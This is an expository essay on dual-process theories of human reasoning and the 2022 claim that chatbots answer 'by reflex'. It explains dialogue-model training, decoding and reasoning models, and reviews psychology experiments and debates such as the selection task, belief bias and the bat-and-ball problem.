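# Dual-process theories of reasoning and the claim that dialogue models reply by reflex

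## The claim that chatbots reply by reflex

Dual-process theories in psychology divide human thinking into two kinds. Type 1 processing is fast and automatic, while Type 2 processing is slower and needs working memory, the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information while thinking. Many readers know them as System 1 and System 2, the labels in Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). Psychologists developed these theories to explain how people reason and where they go wrong. In 2022, computer scientists at the University of Southern California applied them to chatbots.

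In *Reflect, Not Reflex*, Zhou, Cho and colleagues (2022) sought to explain why chatbots so often give dull answers. They called the usual way of producing a reply "reflexive" because the program goes directly from the conversation so far to the next turn. They argued that this method mostly models System 1, which they described as intuitive and associative, and lacks "a more deliberative and logical" System 2.

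The instructions for the people who rated replies include a simple example of a dull one. One speaker says "I love tennis." The answer "That's nice" is generic because it would fit dozens of other conversations. "Me too, I can't get enough of Roger Federer!" is specific because it takes up what the speaker is talking about. In a longer example from the same paper, a speaker phones a forgetful patient every day to make sure he takes his medicine, and has noticed his health improving. The replies from GPT-3, a large language model built by OpenAI, included "That is good" and "Well, you are a good doctor." A person working from a likely backstory, that the patient had not been getting better, asked what had made the speaker notice the missed doses.

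The argument behind the claim starts from common ground, the knowledge and beliefs that people in a conversation share and believe they share. Speakers leave much of it unsaid because they try to use as little effort as possible. People talking face to face can fill some of the gaps from gestures and expressions. Chatbots often receive only text, so Zhou and colleagues concluded that they must depend heavily on inference about what the speaker feels, what happened earlier and what may happen next. On this account, people use the history of a conversation to work out the common ground, then use the common ground to form a reply. Ordinary training data contain the history and the reply but not the common ground, so a model gets no examples of how or why a person arrived at the reply.

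In the abstract, Zhou and colleagues write that they demonstrate the cause of generic replies, but in the introduction they only "conjecture" that the missing step is a crucial bottleneck. Their comparison with dual-process theory is two sentences long.

### How a dialogue model produces a reply

A dialogue model produces the next turn of a conversation from the turns so far, a task called response generation. In *Recent Advances in Deep Learning Based Dialogue Systems*, Ni, Young and colleagues (2021) describe this task as mapping the tokens of the user's message to the tokens of a response. Some systems retrieve a reply from a stored set. Generative systems compose a reply that may never have appeared in their training data, and Ni and colleagues describe generative systems as prone to dull responses.

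Chatbots such as Meena, which Google researchers presented in 2020, and LaMDA, a Google model from 2022, write replies one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Meena had a vocabulary of about 8,000 tokens, and LaMDA had 32,000. To choose each token, the program runs the conversation so far through a neural network, a stack of layers that perform arithmetic on the tokens. Training sets the network's parameters, the numbers that govern this arithmetic. LaMDA's largest version has 64 layers and 137 billion parameters. One run through all the layers, called a forward pass, produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. The program picks one token, adds it to the text and starts another forward pass, so a reply of twenty tokens takes about twenty passes. This procedure does not require a written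 plan of the reply or a description of the other speaker, though the layers may compute something similar internally.

The training examples come from recorded conversations. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, the paper that introduced Meena, took public social media threads and treated each message as a reply to the messages before it, up to seven of them. Filtering out spam, near-copies and offensive text left 867 million pairs of context and reply. Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, give the standard quantity that such training makes as small as possible:

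$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the conversation so far, *y*ₜ is the token at position *t* in the reply a person wrote, and *y*₍<ₜ₎ is the reply's earlier tokens. A token the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and one it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. Training lowers the sum by raising the probability of what people wrote. The formula has no term for whether the reply was interesting or whether its writer understood the speaker. Researchers often report the result as perplexity, which is lower when prediction is better and cannot fall below one. Meena's best perplexity was 10.2, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among ten equally likely tokens at every step.

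Training gives the model its probabilities, and a separate procedure called decoding chooses words from them. Greedy search takes the most probable token each time. Beam search keeps several partial replies alive at once, extends each of them and retains those with the highest overall probability. Sampling draws the next token at random in proportion to its probability, and a setting called temperature, *T*, controls how adventurous the draw is. If *z*ᵢ is the network's score for token *i*, then

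$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a probability of 67 percent at a temperature of 1, 87 percent at 0.5 and 51 percent at 2. Adiwardana and colleagues observed that low temperatures favor common, safe words, while high ones favor rarer words, such as relevant names, but increase the risk of error.

Their test question, "Why do you like the ocean?", shows how much this choice matters. With beam search, the network produced a list of near-duplicates such as "I don't like the ocean. I love the ocean." With sampling, the same network produced a specific reply about snorkeling, a move to Hawaii and a college course in marine biology, none of which could be true of a chatbot. Meena eventually sampled twenty replies and kept the most probable. Roller and colleagues disagreed that beam search was to blame for dull replies. They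 got good results from it by setting a minimum reply length, and found that this constraint largely controlled how dull the replies were.

### From sequence-to-sequence chatbots to reasoning models

Older chatbots mostly depended on handwritten rules or on long chains of separate components. In *A Neural Conversational Model*, Vinyals and Le (2015) replaced these with a single sequence-to-sequence network, which reads a message and then writes the answer one token at a time. They trained one version on helpdesk chats and another on 62 million sentences from film subtitles. When asked about the purpose of emotions, the subtitle model replied that it did not know. It gave its job as lawyer and, when the question was reworded, as doctor. Vinyals and Le reported that the answers were short and sometimes unsatisfying. They also doubted the training objective, writing that people talk to exchange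 information over a longer stretch, whereas the network only predicts the next step. They therefore suspected that something was missing between message and reply seven years before the System 1 label was applied to the problem.

Between 2020 and 2022 the models became far larger. Meena had 2.6 billion parameters. Roller and colleagues built Facebook's BlenderBot, which had up to 9.4 billion, and trained it first on Reddit threads and then on conversations selected for personality, knowledge and empathy. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) trained LaMDA on 1.56 trillion words of dialogue and web text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters but no special training for dialogue. Users prompted it to converse by placing a few sample exchanges before the new one, so that the model would continue in the same manner. Zhou and colleagues tested their idea on two of these models, BlenderBot and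 GPT-3, by having them take an inference question into account before replying.

Some systems of this period evaluated candidate replies before responding. LaMDA generated several, filtered out unsafe ones, checked claims against outside sources and ranked the rest. But choosing among finished replies is different from working out what a speaker feels or knows, the step Zhou and colleagues found missing.

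The third generation changed the target of training. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They hired about 40 contractors. First the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Then the contractors ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a contractor would prefer. Finally the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the first model's parameters toward outputs that the reward model scored higher. The contractors preferred the answers of a resulting model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more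 than a hundred times its size. Only 8.4 percent of the prompts used for the rankings were chat, so the result mostly concerns instructions rather than small talk. It still matters for the reflex claim, because a model trained this way is no longer trained simply to produce the likeliest reply, yet it can still answer directly, without writing out any inference first.

Reasoning models write text before the answer. The first widely known one was OpenAI's o1, released in an early version in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) describes a model that produces a long chain of thought before it responds. The Chinese company DeepSeek-AI published a detailed training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers gave a language model a template that called for reasoning and then an answer, each enclosed in markers. The model made 16 attempts at each training question.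 Simple rules rewarded correct final answers and adherence to the format, but nobody graded the reasoning itself. Training then made attempts that scored above the group's average more probable. During training, the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent, and its written reasoning grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens.

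A model produces each token of written reasoning with a forward pass and a decoding choice, just as it produces each token of a reply like "That's nice." When it reasons first, its answer depends on the reasoning text as well as on the conversation. By late 2026, reasoning before answering has become standard in top-end models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists thinking as always on, though OpenAI still lets developers switch reasoning off in its faster GPT-6.1 Terra.

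### Three assertions in one claim

Zhou and colleagues claim that chatbot replies are generic, that they are generic because a step of inference is missing, and that this step corresponds to System 2 in human psychology. Each of these claims can be true or false without the others.

Researchers use human raters to judge whether a chatbot's replies are generic. Adiwardana and colleagues had raters judge first whether a reply made sense and then whether it was specific to the context. To show why the second question was necessary, they built GenericBot, which answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Raters found 70 percent of its replies sensible, against 62 percent for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot of the time. They rated none of GenericBot's replies as specific, against 39 percent of DialoGPT's. Thoppilan and colleagues later added a third question, whether the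 reply was interesting, and Zhou and colleagues adopted all three. Raters marked only 75 percent of human turns in free conversation as specific. Genericness is a matter of degree, and a measurement from 2022 does not show how assistants reply now.

It is harder to show that chatbots give dull replies because they lack a separate inference step. Meena's two sets of answers about the ocean came from the same network without such a step, and differed because of the decoding method. Across many versions of Meena, replies also became more specific as perplexity fell, with a correlation (*R*²) of 0.94 on a fixed set of conversations. Better prediction and better decoding can therefore both reduce dullness without a separate inference step. This does not refute Zhou and colleagues, since a problem can have several causes, but an improvement after adding an inference step does not prove that the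 lack of one caused the dullness.

The comparison with System 2 depends on how people understand dialogue. If a listener immediately and effortlessly grasps that the caller in the medicine example is proud of the patient's recovery, the missing step would belong to Type 1 processing, and a model without it would lack part of human intuition. The causal explanation could then still be right, but the psychological label would be wrong. A model might also come up with the marine biology course in Hawaii without anything that resembles Type 2 processing.

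The separation matters in practice for reasoning models, because they have a step before the reply that helps with some tasks. OpenAI asked human trainers to compare answers without knowing which model had written them. The trainers preferred o1-preview to its predecessor GPT-4o by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural language tasks.

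## What dual-process theories of reasoning say

Zhou and colleagues described System 1 as associative and System 2 as logical, using terms from a theory that psychologists had been revising since 1975. By 2022, two of its leading theorists, Jonathan Evans of the University of Plymouth and Keith Stanovich of the University of Toronto, had dropped the labels "System 1" and "System 2" and no longer defined either kind of thinking as associative or logical. Their reasons go back to experiments on how people solve puzzles in logic and probability.

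### Four cards and the reasons for choosing them

The British psychologist Peter Wason devised the selection task in 1966. A participant sees four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7, and knows that each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The experimenter gives the rule that if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other. The participant must pick the cards to turn over to find out whether the rule is true. Only a card with an A and a number other than 3 would break it, so the right choice is the A and the 7. About one person in ten makes that choice. Most people pick the A alone or the A and the 3, although nothing on the back of the 3 could break the rule.

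Wason first thought that people were trying to confirm the rule. *Human Reasoning* (Over and Evans, 2024) describes an experiment that ruled this out. In 1973 Evans and Lynch added a "not" to the rule, so that it became "If a card has an A on one side, it does *not* have a 3 on the other." People trying to confirm this rule should have picked the A and the 7. They still picked the A and the 3, which was now the right answer because a card with both would break the rule. People apparently picked the cards named in the rule, with or without the "not", a tendency psychologists call matching bias.

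In a 1975 experiment, Wason and Evans had each participant do the task with and without the "not" and write a short justification for each card. Half the participants started with each version. Their choices followed matching bias both times, but their written reasons changed to fit the rule. People wrote that they wanted to prove the rule false when it contained the "not", and seemed to understand the problem, but wrote that they wanted to prove the rule true when it didn't. Even those who began with the "not" lost their apparent insight when it was removed. Wason and Evans concluded that the choices had unconscious causes and that conscious reasoning had only produced justifications for them. Their paper's title introduced the term "dual processes" to research on reasoning, and Lucas and Ball replicated the essential findings in 2005.

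In this first version of the theory, conscious thought explained choices but did not control them. Evans gave it a larger role in the heuristic-analytic theory of 1989, summarized in *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition* (Evans, 2008). Heuristic processes, which run before a person is aware of them, select the parts of a problem that seem relevant and bring in related knowledge. Analytic processes then reason only about what the heuristic processes have selected. A mistake can therefore occur before any reasoning starts, if the heuristic processes omit something relevant or include something irrelevant. In the selection task they omit the 7, and careful thought about the A and the 3 does not correct the omission. In support of the theory, Roberts and Newton found that matching bias grew when people had to answer quickly. In 2006 Evans revised the theory so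 that a heuristic process could also supply the answer directly, unless analytic reasoning intervened.

### Belief against logic

The other main evidence came from syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In 1983 Evans, Barston and Pollard asked students whether conclusions, some believable and some not, followed necessarily from their premises. One argument went roughly like this: nothing addictive is cheap, and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow, because both premises could still hold if expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things. Students accepted it 71 percent of the time. They accepted another argument of exactly the same form, which concluded that some millionaires are not rich, only 10 percent of the time.

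Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, give the acceptance rates for all four kinds of argument, combined over three experiments:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

Students accepted valid arguments more often than invalid ones whether or not they believed the conclusion, so they did respond to logic. But a believable conclusion raised acceptance by 33 percentage points for valid arguments and 61 for invalid ones, an effect called belief bias. According to Over and Evans, logic and belief were in conflict within individual students. The effect did not come from a mixture of logical students and credulous ones.

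A single process could respond to both logic and belief, so a conflict between them does not prove that people have two kinds of thinking. Evans and Stanovich concede this and rely more on experiments that interfere with deliberate thought. When people had to answer quickly or keep something else in memory, their accuracy fell and their belief bias rose. If these demands had simply made the task harder, people should have guessed at random, which would have lowered both.

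*In two minds* (Evans, 2003) also cites a brain-imaging study by Goel and Dolan that used problems where belief and logic led to different answers. Correct answers were associated with activity in the right inferior prefrontal cortex, and belief-biased answers with activity in the ventral medial prefrontal cortex. This fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments on time and memory, because activity in two places does not show how the processes there differ.

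### How two processes became two systems

In *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning*, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman (1996) proposed an associative system, which works from similarity and from what has occurred together in time, and a rule-based system, which applies rules to symbols with logical content. The two can produce different answers to the same problem at once. The rule-based system can suppress the associative one, but not completely. The experience is like a visual illusion in which two lines with arrowheads pointing in opposite directions still look unequal after the viewer has measured them and found them the same. Gigerenzer and Regier (1996) replied in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?* that Sloman had drawn the distinction too loosely.

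By the late 1990s there were about a dozen such theories, each with its own names for the two kinds of thinking. In a 1999 book, Stanovich compared them, listing the proposed properties of each kind in two columns, which he called System 1 and System 2. He chose neutral labels so as not to favor one theory. The list also made it easy to assume that all the properties in a column belonged together.

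Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, used the two systems in a dispute about human rationality. Many experiments had shown people departing from the rules of logic and probability. Some critics replied that the participants were reasoning well and that the experimenters had applied the wrong standard or asked a question that people reasonably understood differently. Stanovich and West looked at which participants gave the textbook answer. Among about 180 students, scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, correlated at 0.47 with success on syllogisms that set belief against logic, and at 0.39 with success on the selection task. Both correlations are moderate. At 0.47, SAT scores account for about 22 percent of the variation in performance on the syllogisms.

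Their comparison of versions of the selection task is more informative. In a version about travel destinations, only 17 of 214 students chose correctly, and their average SAT score was 83 points higher than the others'. When the rule was that anyone drinking beer must be over 21, 143 of 215 chose correctly, and the gap shrank to 36 points. In a third version, about a store where a manager had to approve large sales, the gap was 9 points and not statistically significant. Stanovich and West explained that people's everyday knowledge of drinking rules already leads them to the right cards, so both systems give the same answer. Measured ability should matter most when the systems give different answers.

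Exceptions include the students' overconfidence in their own knowledge, which had almost no relationship with their SAT scores. In the 2008 review, Evans judged that people of higher ability reason more logically overall but show about as much belief bias as everyone else.

In one disputed puzzle, participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most then rank "bank teller and active feminist" as more probable than "bank teller". This cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Critics pointed out that in ordinary conversation, "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" suggests a bank teller who is not a feminist. Among 150 students, Stanovich and West found that the 121 who made the error scored an average of 82 points lower on the SAT than the 29 who avoided it. They attributed the conversational reading to System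 1, which they also held responsible for working out other people's intentions and responding quickly. They did not deny that this reading was useful.

The inference missing from chatbots may belong to Type 1 processing, since the paper that did much to establish the labels System 1 and System 2 in psychology put the quick reading of intentions in System 1. Over and Evans exclude the wholly unconscious inferences of language comprehension from their account of reasoning. People can also stop and think about what someone meant, which would be deliberate.

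Evans's 2003 article gave the idea of two systems its strongest form, proposing "two minds in one brain". In this account, System 1 is evolutionarily old and shared with other animals. It contains innate behavior and learned associations, and only its final products reach consciousness. System 2 is recent and distinctively human. It is slow and limited by working memory, but it allows what Evans called hypothetical thinking, which means imagining and comparing possible futures. For example, people cannot learn from experience how to avoid a nuclear war, so they have to reason about one that has not happened.

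Five years later Evans doubted that the two columns described two systems. The contents of System 1 cannot have a single evolutionary history, because they include both conditioning, which is ancient and shared with other animals, and the automatic processing of language, which is recent and human. In the 2008 review Evans wrote that a skeptic might find only one firm basis for the various theories: "There is one conscious working memory system and everything else."

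### The bat-and-ball problem

Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* brought the two systems to a general audience. It drew on a theory of judgment that Kahneman published with Shane Frederick in 2002. The book's best-known example is a short arithmetic problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. It takes no effort, because $1.10 divides so easily into a dollar and 10 cents. To check it, a person has to suppose that the ball does cost 10 cents and work out what follows. The bat costs a dollar more, which makes $1.10, and the two together cost $1.20. That is 10 cents too much, so the supposition was wrong. If *x* is the price of the ball in dollars, then

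$$x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10$$

$$2x = 0.10$$

$$x = 0.05$$

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05, for a total of $1.10. A schoolchild could do the arithmetic, yet Kahneman reported that more than half of the Harvard, MIT and Princeton students who tried the problem got it wrong.

Kahneman and Frederick explained many errors of judgment as attribute substitution, in which people answer an easier question than the one they face. In the bat-and-ball problem, ten cents would be correct if the bat cost $1.00, so a person who overlooks the words "more than the ball" has solved that easier problem. In their theory, System 1 proposes an answer and System 2 has to endorse it, which it often does casually.

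The puzzle also shows why an answer alone is poor evidence of how someone reached it. A person who has seen the problem before may reply "5 cents" at once from memory. Another may try to check, lose track of the numbers and answer "10 cents" after a minute's work.

### Default answers and competing answers

In the bat-and-ball problem, an answer comes first and a check may follow. Evans called theories with this structure default-interventionist. Type 1 processing supplies a default answer, and Type 2 processing may leave it alone, change it or replace it. Evans, Stanovich and Kahneman all favor this model. In Sloman's parallel-competitive theory, both kinds of processing work on the problem from the start and each produces an answer. Any conflict between the answers has to be resolved afterward.

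Evans and Stanovich give two reasons for preferring the default-interventionist model. First, Type 1 processing is usually much faster than Type 2, so if the two ran in parallel, the Type 1 answer would have to wait for the Type 2 answer before they could compete. Second, working memory is too limited to use on every problem. They therefore expect most behavior to follow defaults, with Type 2 processing intervening only when difficulty, novelty and motivation combine to require it.

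The models are less distinct than their names suggest. Kahneman and Frederick wrote in 2002 that the two systems can be active at the same time and compete for control of the response, which sounds like a parallel model. Evans nevertheless classed their theory as default-interventionist, because the intuitive answer comes first and then passes or fails a check. Critics of both models, including De Neys, question the assumption that some answers cannot come from intuition.

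The claim about chatbots fits the default-interventionist model best. In this model, a person who never used Type 2 processing would still have an answer to everything, because Type 1 processing would supply a default, and some of those answers would be good. Zhou and colleagues similarly described a program that always produces a reply, often an acceptable one, and never reconsiders it.

### What defines the two types

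In their 2013 paper, Evans and Stanovich separated the properties that define each type of processing from those that tend to accompany it. The table gives their division, slightly reworded.

| Status | Type 1 processing | Type 2 processing |
|---|---|---|
| Defining | Does without working memory | Needs working memory |
| Defining | Autonomous | Cognitive decoupling and mental simulation |
| Correlate | Fast | Slow |
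| Correlate | Associative | Rule-based |
| Correlate | Biased answers | Answers that meet the accepted standard |
| Correlate | Tied to context | Abstract |
| Correlate | Automatic | Controlled |
| Correlate | Not conscious | Conscious |
| Correlate | Many operations at once | One operation after another |
| Correlate | Large capacity | Small capacity |
| Correlate | Decisions from experience | Decisions from expected consequences |
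| Correlate | Unrelated to cognitive ability | Related to cognitive ability |

A process is autonomous if it runs whenever its trigger appears, without direction from higher-level goals. This broad category includes some emotional responses, habits acquired without awareness, and skills practiced until they need no attention.

Cognitive decoupling means keeping an imagined situation separate from one's beliefs about the real one. A student judging the cigarette argument has to reason from the premise that nothing addictive is cheap, regardless of what the student knows about actual prices. A person checking the bat-and-ball answer has to suppose that the ball costs 10 cents without yet accepting it as fact. Stanovich's definition had emphasized decoupling, while Evans's had emphasized working memory. Stanovich and Evans argue that the two definitions are compatible, since people use working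 memory to keep a supposition in mind and separate from belief.

The correlates are real tendencies, but each has exceptions. The clearest exceptions involve rules. Someone who has practiced a rule for years can apply it automatically, so the processing is both rule-based and Type 1. In a sense, every automatic process that a computer can simulate follows rules. The word "associative" doesn't describe all Type 1 processing either. Evans noted in 2008 that it fits Sloman's theory but not the theories that contrast heuristic with analytic thought, in which the fast process selects what seems relevant.

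Older lists of System 2 properties included "logical", as the opposite of "pragmatic". The 2013 table leaves it out and lists the closest properties, rule-based processing and correct answers, as correlates. Evans had already warned against equating System 2 with a logic in the mind, since System 2 also includes imagining possible events and holding back a first response.

The two words that Zhou and colleagues used to connect chatbots with psychology are therefore poor tests of the connection. A neural network that learns which words tend to follow which may well be associative, but that does not make its processing Type 1. Nor is a reply Type 2 just because it follows logically from the conversation. Under the definitions, the relevant questions are whether a model has anything that functions as working memory and whether it can keep a supposition about the speaker separate from what the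 speaker wrote.

Evans and Stanovich dropped the names "System 1" and "System 2" because the names had come to imply too much. Some authors used them to mean two minds with separate evolutionary origins, while others meant only two ways of processing information. The names also suggested that the brain has exactly two systems. Stanovich had already begun to write of "the autonomous set of systems", and Over and Evans report arguments that the deliberate side also has more than one system. The terms "Type 1" and "Type 2" distinguish two kinds of process without specifying how many systems carry them out.

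Evans had meanwhile collected the mistakes that the long lists encouraged. Evans and Stanovich write that the most persistent is the belief that Type 1 processing causes all errors and Type 2 processing always leads to correct answers. Intuition works well in what they call a benign environment, where a person has had plenty of practice with useful cues and isn't being manipulated. It works badly in a hostile one, such as a supermarket laid out to make customers spend more. Type 2 processing can itself be biased, for instance when a person searches selectively for ways to support a conclusion. In the selection task, people can even use it to defend a wrong choice with logical-sounding reasons.

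In a 2012 chapter, Evans rejected two further assumptions: that Type 1 thinking depends on context while Type 2 thinking is abstract, and that a fast answer must come from Type 1 processing. People often deliberate about concrete matters, such as which of two apartments to rent, and they can deliberate quickly and carelessly. Within Type 2 thinking, Evans and Stanovich distinguish modes of processing, which vary by degree from quick and casual to slow and careful. Response time therefore cannot establish which type of processing produced an answer, though a time limit does make Type 2 processing harder. In the talk abstract *Dual Process Theories of Thinking and Reasoning*, Evans also called the usual pairing of Type 2 with conscious, controlled thought "highly problematic".

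### The algorithmic mind and the reflective mind

Two people who both say that the ball costs 10 cents may have failed for different reasons. One may never have thought to check the answer, while the other saw that it needed checking but could not keep the numbers straight. To account for this difference, Stanovich divided Type 2 thinking into the algorithmic mind and the reflective mind. The algorithmic mind deliberates by holding back the first answer and keeping the supposition separate while the person reasons about it. The reflective mind contains the goals and habits of thought that start this deliberation. Stanovich calls the source of Type 1 processing the autonomous mind, so the full model has three parts.

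Researchers measure the two parts of Type 2 thinking differently. Intelligence tests measure how well people can sustain deliberate thought when they try. Measures of thinking dispositions assess what people tend to do, such as gather information before making up their minds, look for other points of view, or match the strength of an opinion to the evidence. The model puts these parts in a hierarchy in which the reflective mind starts an override of the default answer and the algorithmic mind carries it out.

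Stanovich found that dispositions toward critical thinking helped predict performance on reasoning tasks even after accounting for differences in cognitive ability. A 2010 study by Evans and colleagues separates ability from its use more directly. Participants of higher ability suppressed their belief bias only when the instructions specifically told them to reason logically and draw necessary conclusions. They were able to suppress the bias but did not do so until told to reason this way. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether people of higher ability show less belief bias.

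A chatbot that gives a generic reply could likewise be unable to make the relevant inference about the speaker, or able to make it but lack anything to trigger it. Saying that the chatbot lacks System 2 does not distinguish between these possibilities. Zhou and colleagues had their models consider an inference question before replying, so the researchers had already decided that an inference was needed, which in Stanovich's terms is a function of the reflective mind.

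## Disputes over whether human thinking divides in two

Evans and Stanovich wrote their 2013 paper to answer critics, several of whom thought that one kind of process could explain human reasoning. Evans and Stanovich grouped the critics' objections into five: the definitions were vague, the listed features did not occur together, the two kinds of thinking were ends of a continuum, a single process could explain the same results, and the evidence was weak. They accepted much of the first two but complained that the critics attacked dual-process theories as a class and ignored the differences between them.

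### Vague labels and loose features

By 2004 Stanovich could list 23 dual-process theories. Their labels for the two kinds of thinking included implicit and explicit, impulsive and reflective, and experiential and rational. Evans and Stanovich agree that this variety caused confusion and that many of the distinctions are hard to pin down. The line between conscious and unconscious thinking, for example, is unclear because scholars dispute what consciousness is and both types of processing can have conscious and unconscious aspects. Other labels are evaluative. The psychologist Seymour Epstein called one of his two systems "rational", which implies that deliberate thought is always correct. Evans and Stanovich object that only a whole person can be rational or irrational, while a process such as face recognition can only be efficient or inefficient.

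Keren and Schul (2009) made the second criticism most forcefully in *Two Is Not Always Better Than One*, which questioned both the coherence of two-system theories and the evidence that the systems exist. Their main argument was that the features assigned to each system do not always appear together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer expressed this argument numerically in 2011. Six features with two possible values each can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, but if each system needed its full set of features, only two of those combinations would ever occur.

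Evans and Stanovich call this a straw man. They know of no theorist who proposed such perfect alignment, and they doubt that any theory in psychology could meet that standard. They argue that one feature is enough to establish a difference in kind, if all processes of one type have it and none of the other type do.

Five years later, David Melnikoff and John Bargh of Yale University argued that nobody had shown that consciousness, efficiency, intention and control go together. A group that included De Neys, Evans and Stanovich replied that a dual-process theory could rest on a single dichotomy. Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Insidious Number Two*, answered that such a theory would be empty. If the defining feature goes with nothing else, knowing that a process is Type 2 does not let a psychologist predict whether it will be slow, effortful or accurate. They also quoted passages in which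 members of the group still described Type 1 processing as fast and Type 2 as slow.

This objection works against the minimal theory in the group's reply, but it is weaker against the 2013 theory, in which Evans and Stanovich derived several of the correlates from the definition. Working memory has limited capacity, so processing that depends on it should be slow and take one step at a time, and people with more capacity should do it better. Experiments could falsify these predictions. But the theory then needs some of its features to occur together, contrary to what the group wrote in 2018.

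### Two kinds or a sliding scale

People can think about a problem with any degree of care. The psychologists Magda Osman and Stephen Newstead took this kind of continuous variation as evidence against two distinct types of thinking. Evans and Stanovich reply that the variation lies within Type 2 processing. Newstead also cited a study in which superstitious thinking did not correlate with people's faith in their intuition, although both supposedly belonged to System 1. Evans and Stanovich answer that superstition is a habit in how people regulate their beliefs, which is a Type 2 function, so they would not expect a correlation.

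The reply is consistent, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a defender can assign almost any gradual variation to Type 2. Osman responded in a commentary, *A Case Study* (2013), that the evidence could support differences of quantity between the two proposed types. For example, working memory is supposed to separate them, but a task can burden it slightly or heavily, and the definition does not specify how slight a burden counts as none.

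### One process that follows rules

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer proposed that intuition and deliberation both work by applying rules. On this view, a student who accepts the invalid argument about cigarettes has two conflicting rules, one favoring believable conclusions and one favoring conclusions that follow from the premises. Evans and Stanovich agree that both kinds of thinking follow rules in some sense, but deny that this makes them one process, because two different mechanisms can each follow rules.

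Since a conflict between logic and belief cannot settle the question, Evans and Stanovich turn to brain imaging, correlations with ability and experiments that hinder deliberation. In 2006, De Neys found that people who avoided the error in the Linda problem took longer than those who made it, and that participants gave far fewer correct answers when they had to hold something else in memory. In a 2004 imaging study of choices about money, decisions based on immediate rewards were associated with the limbic system, and those based on deferred rewards with frontal regions of the brain.

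Evans and Stanovich also observe that most participants who answer a reasoning problem correctly can explain how they did it. But Evans and Stanovich know of no participant who gave belief bias or matching bias as the reason for a wrong answer. People who make these errors instead offer a logical-sounding justification, as Wason and Evans found in 1975.

A critic could still explain most of this with one process that takes more or less effort. Thinking harder would take longer, be disrupted more by a memory task and come more easily to people of higher ability. Evans and Stanovich anticipate the argument that hurried people fall back on low-effort rules, but find it implausible because so many differences between intuitive and reasoned answers look like differences in kind. That is a judgment about the weight of the evidence, and it does not rule out a single process.

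In *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich's paper, Kruglanski wrote that their default-interventionist model seems similar to the single-process "unimodel" they contest. The models are similar in that people answer with little effort by default and put in more when they have the reason and the capacity. The remaining disagreement is about whether the extra effort brings in a different mechanism or more of the same one. Evans and Stanovich hold that it brings in a different one, because people need working memory to reason about situations they only imagine.

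### The assumption that some answers require deliberation

De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, left open whether there is one process or two, but argued against exclusivity, the assumption that certain answers can come only from deliberation, not intuition.

One of its examples is a choice between two trays of marbles. The small tray holds 10 marbles, one of them red, and the large tray holds 100, nine of them red. A player who draws a red marble wins a prize. The small tray gives a 10 percent chance of winning and the large tray only 9 percent, but people often choose the large one because it contains more red marbles. In the usual dual-process explanation, people respond intuitively to the number of red marbles and consider the proportions only when they deliberate, so a person who picks the small tray must have deliberated.

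The exclusivity assumption applies to problems where a tempting answer conflicts with the logical one. It allows that intuition can be right elsewhere, as when an educated adult adds two and two without deliberating. De Neys also finds the assumption in moral psychology, where an influential theory holds that people must deliberate before they can approve of sacrificing one person to save five. Researchers on cooperation have made it too, but they disagree about whether generosity is the intuitive response and selfishness the deliberate one, or the reverse.

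Some evidence supported the assumption, including the correlations with ability and the effects of time limits and memory tasks. But these effects are small when measured on a large scale. De Neys cites a 2020 study by Lawson, Larrick and Soll in which such constraints reduced accuracy on a wide range of reasoning problems from 62 to 52 percent. If people could reach the correct answers only by deliberating, and the constraints prevented most deliberation, accuracy should have fallen much further. In a 2019 analysis of experiments on cooperation, limiting deliberation or encouraging intuition raised the share of generous choices by an average of only 3.1 percent.

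### Two answers to the same problem

More direct evidence comes from the two-response experiment, which Valerie Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2011. Participants first give the answer that comes to mind, as quickly as they can. They then see the problem again and answer after thinking for as long as they like.

Researchers usually add a deadline, a memory task or both to keep people from deliberating before their first answer. In *Adieu Bias* (2024), a study of French speakers, participants briefly saw a three-by-three grid with four dots and had to remember the pattern. They then had three seconds to give a first answer to a probability problem. Earlier tests had indicated that people needed about three seconds just to read the question, move the mouse and click. After answering, participants had to pick the dot pattern from four choices.

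A participant's two answers can form any of four patterns:

| First answer | Second answer | Usual interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | The intuitive error stood |
| Wrong | Right | Deliberation corrected the error |
| Right | Right | Intuition already had the answer |
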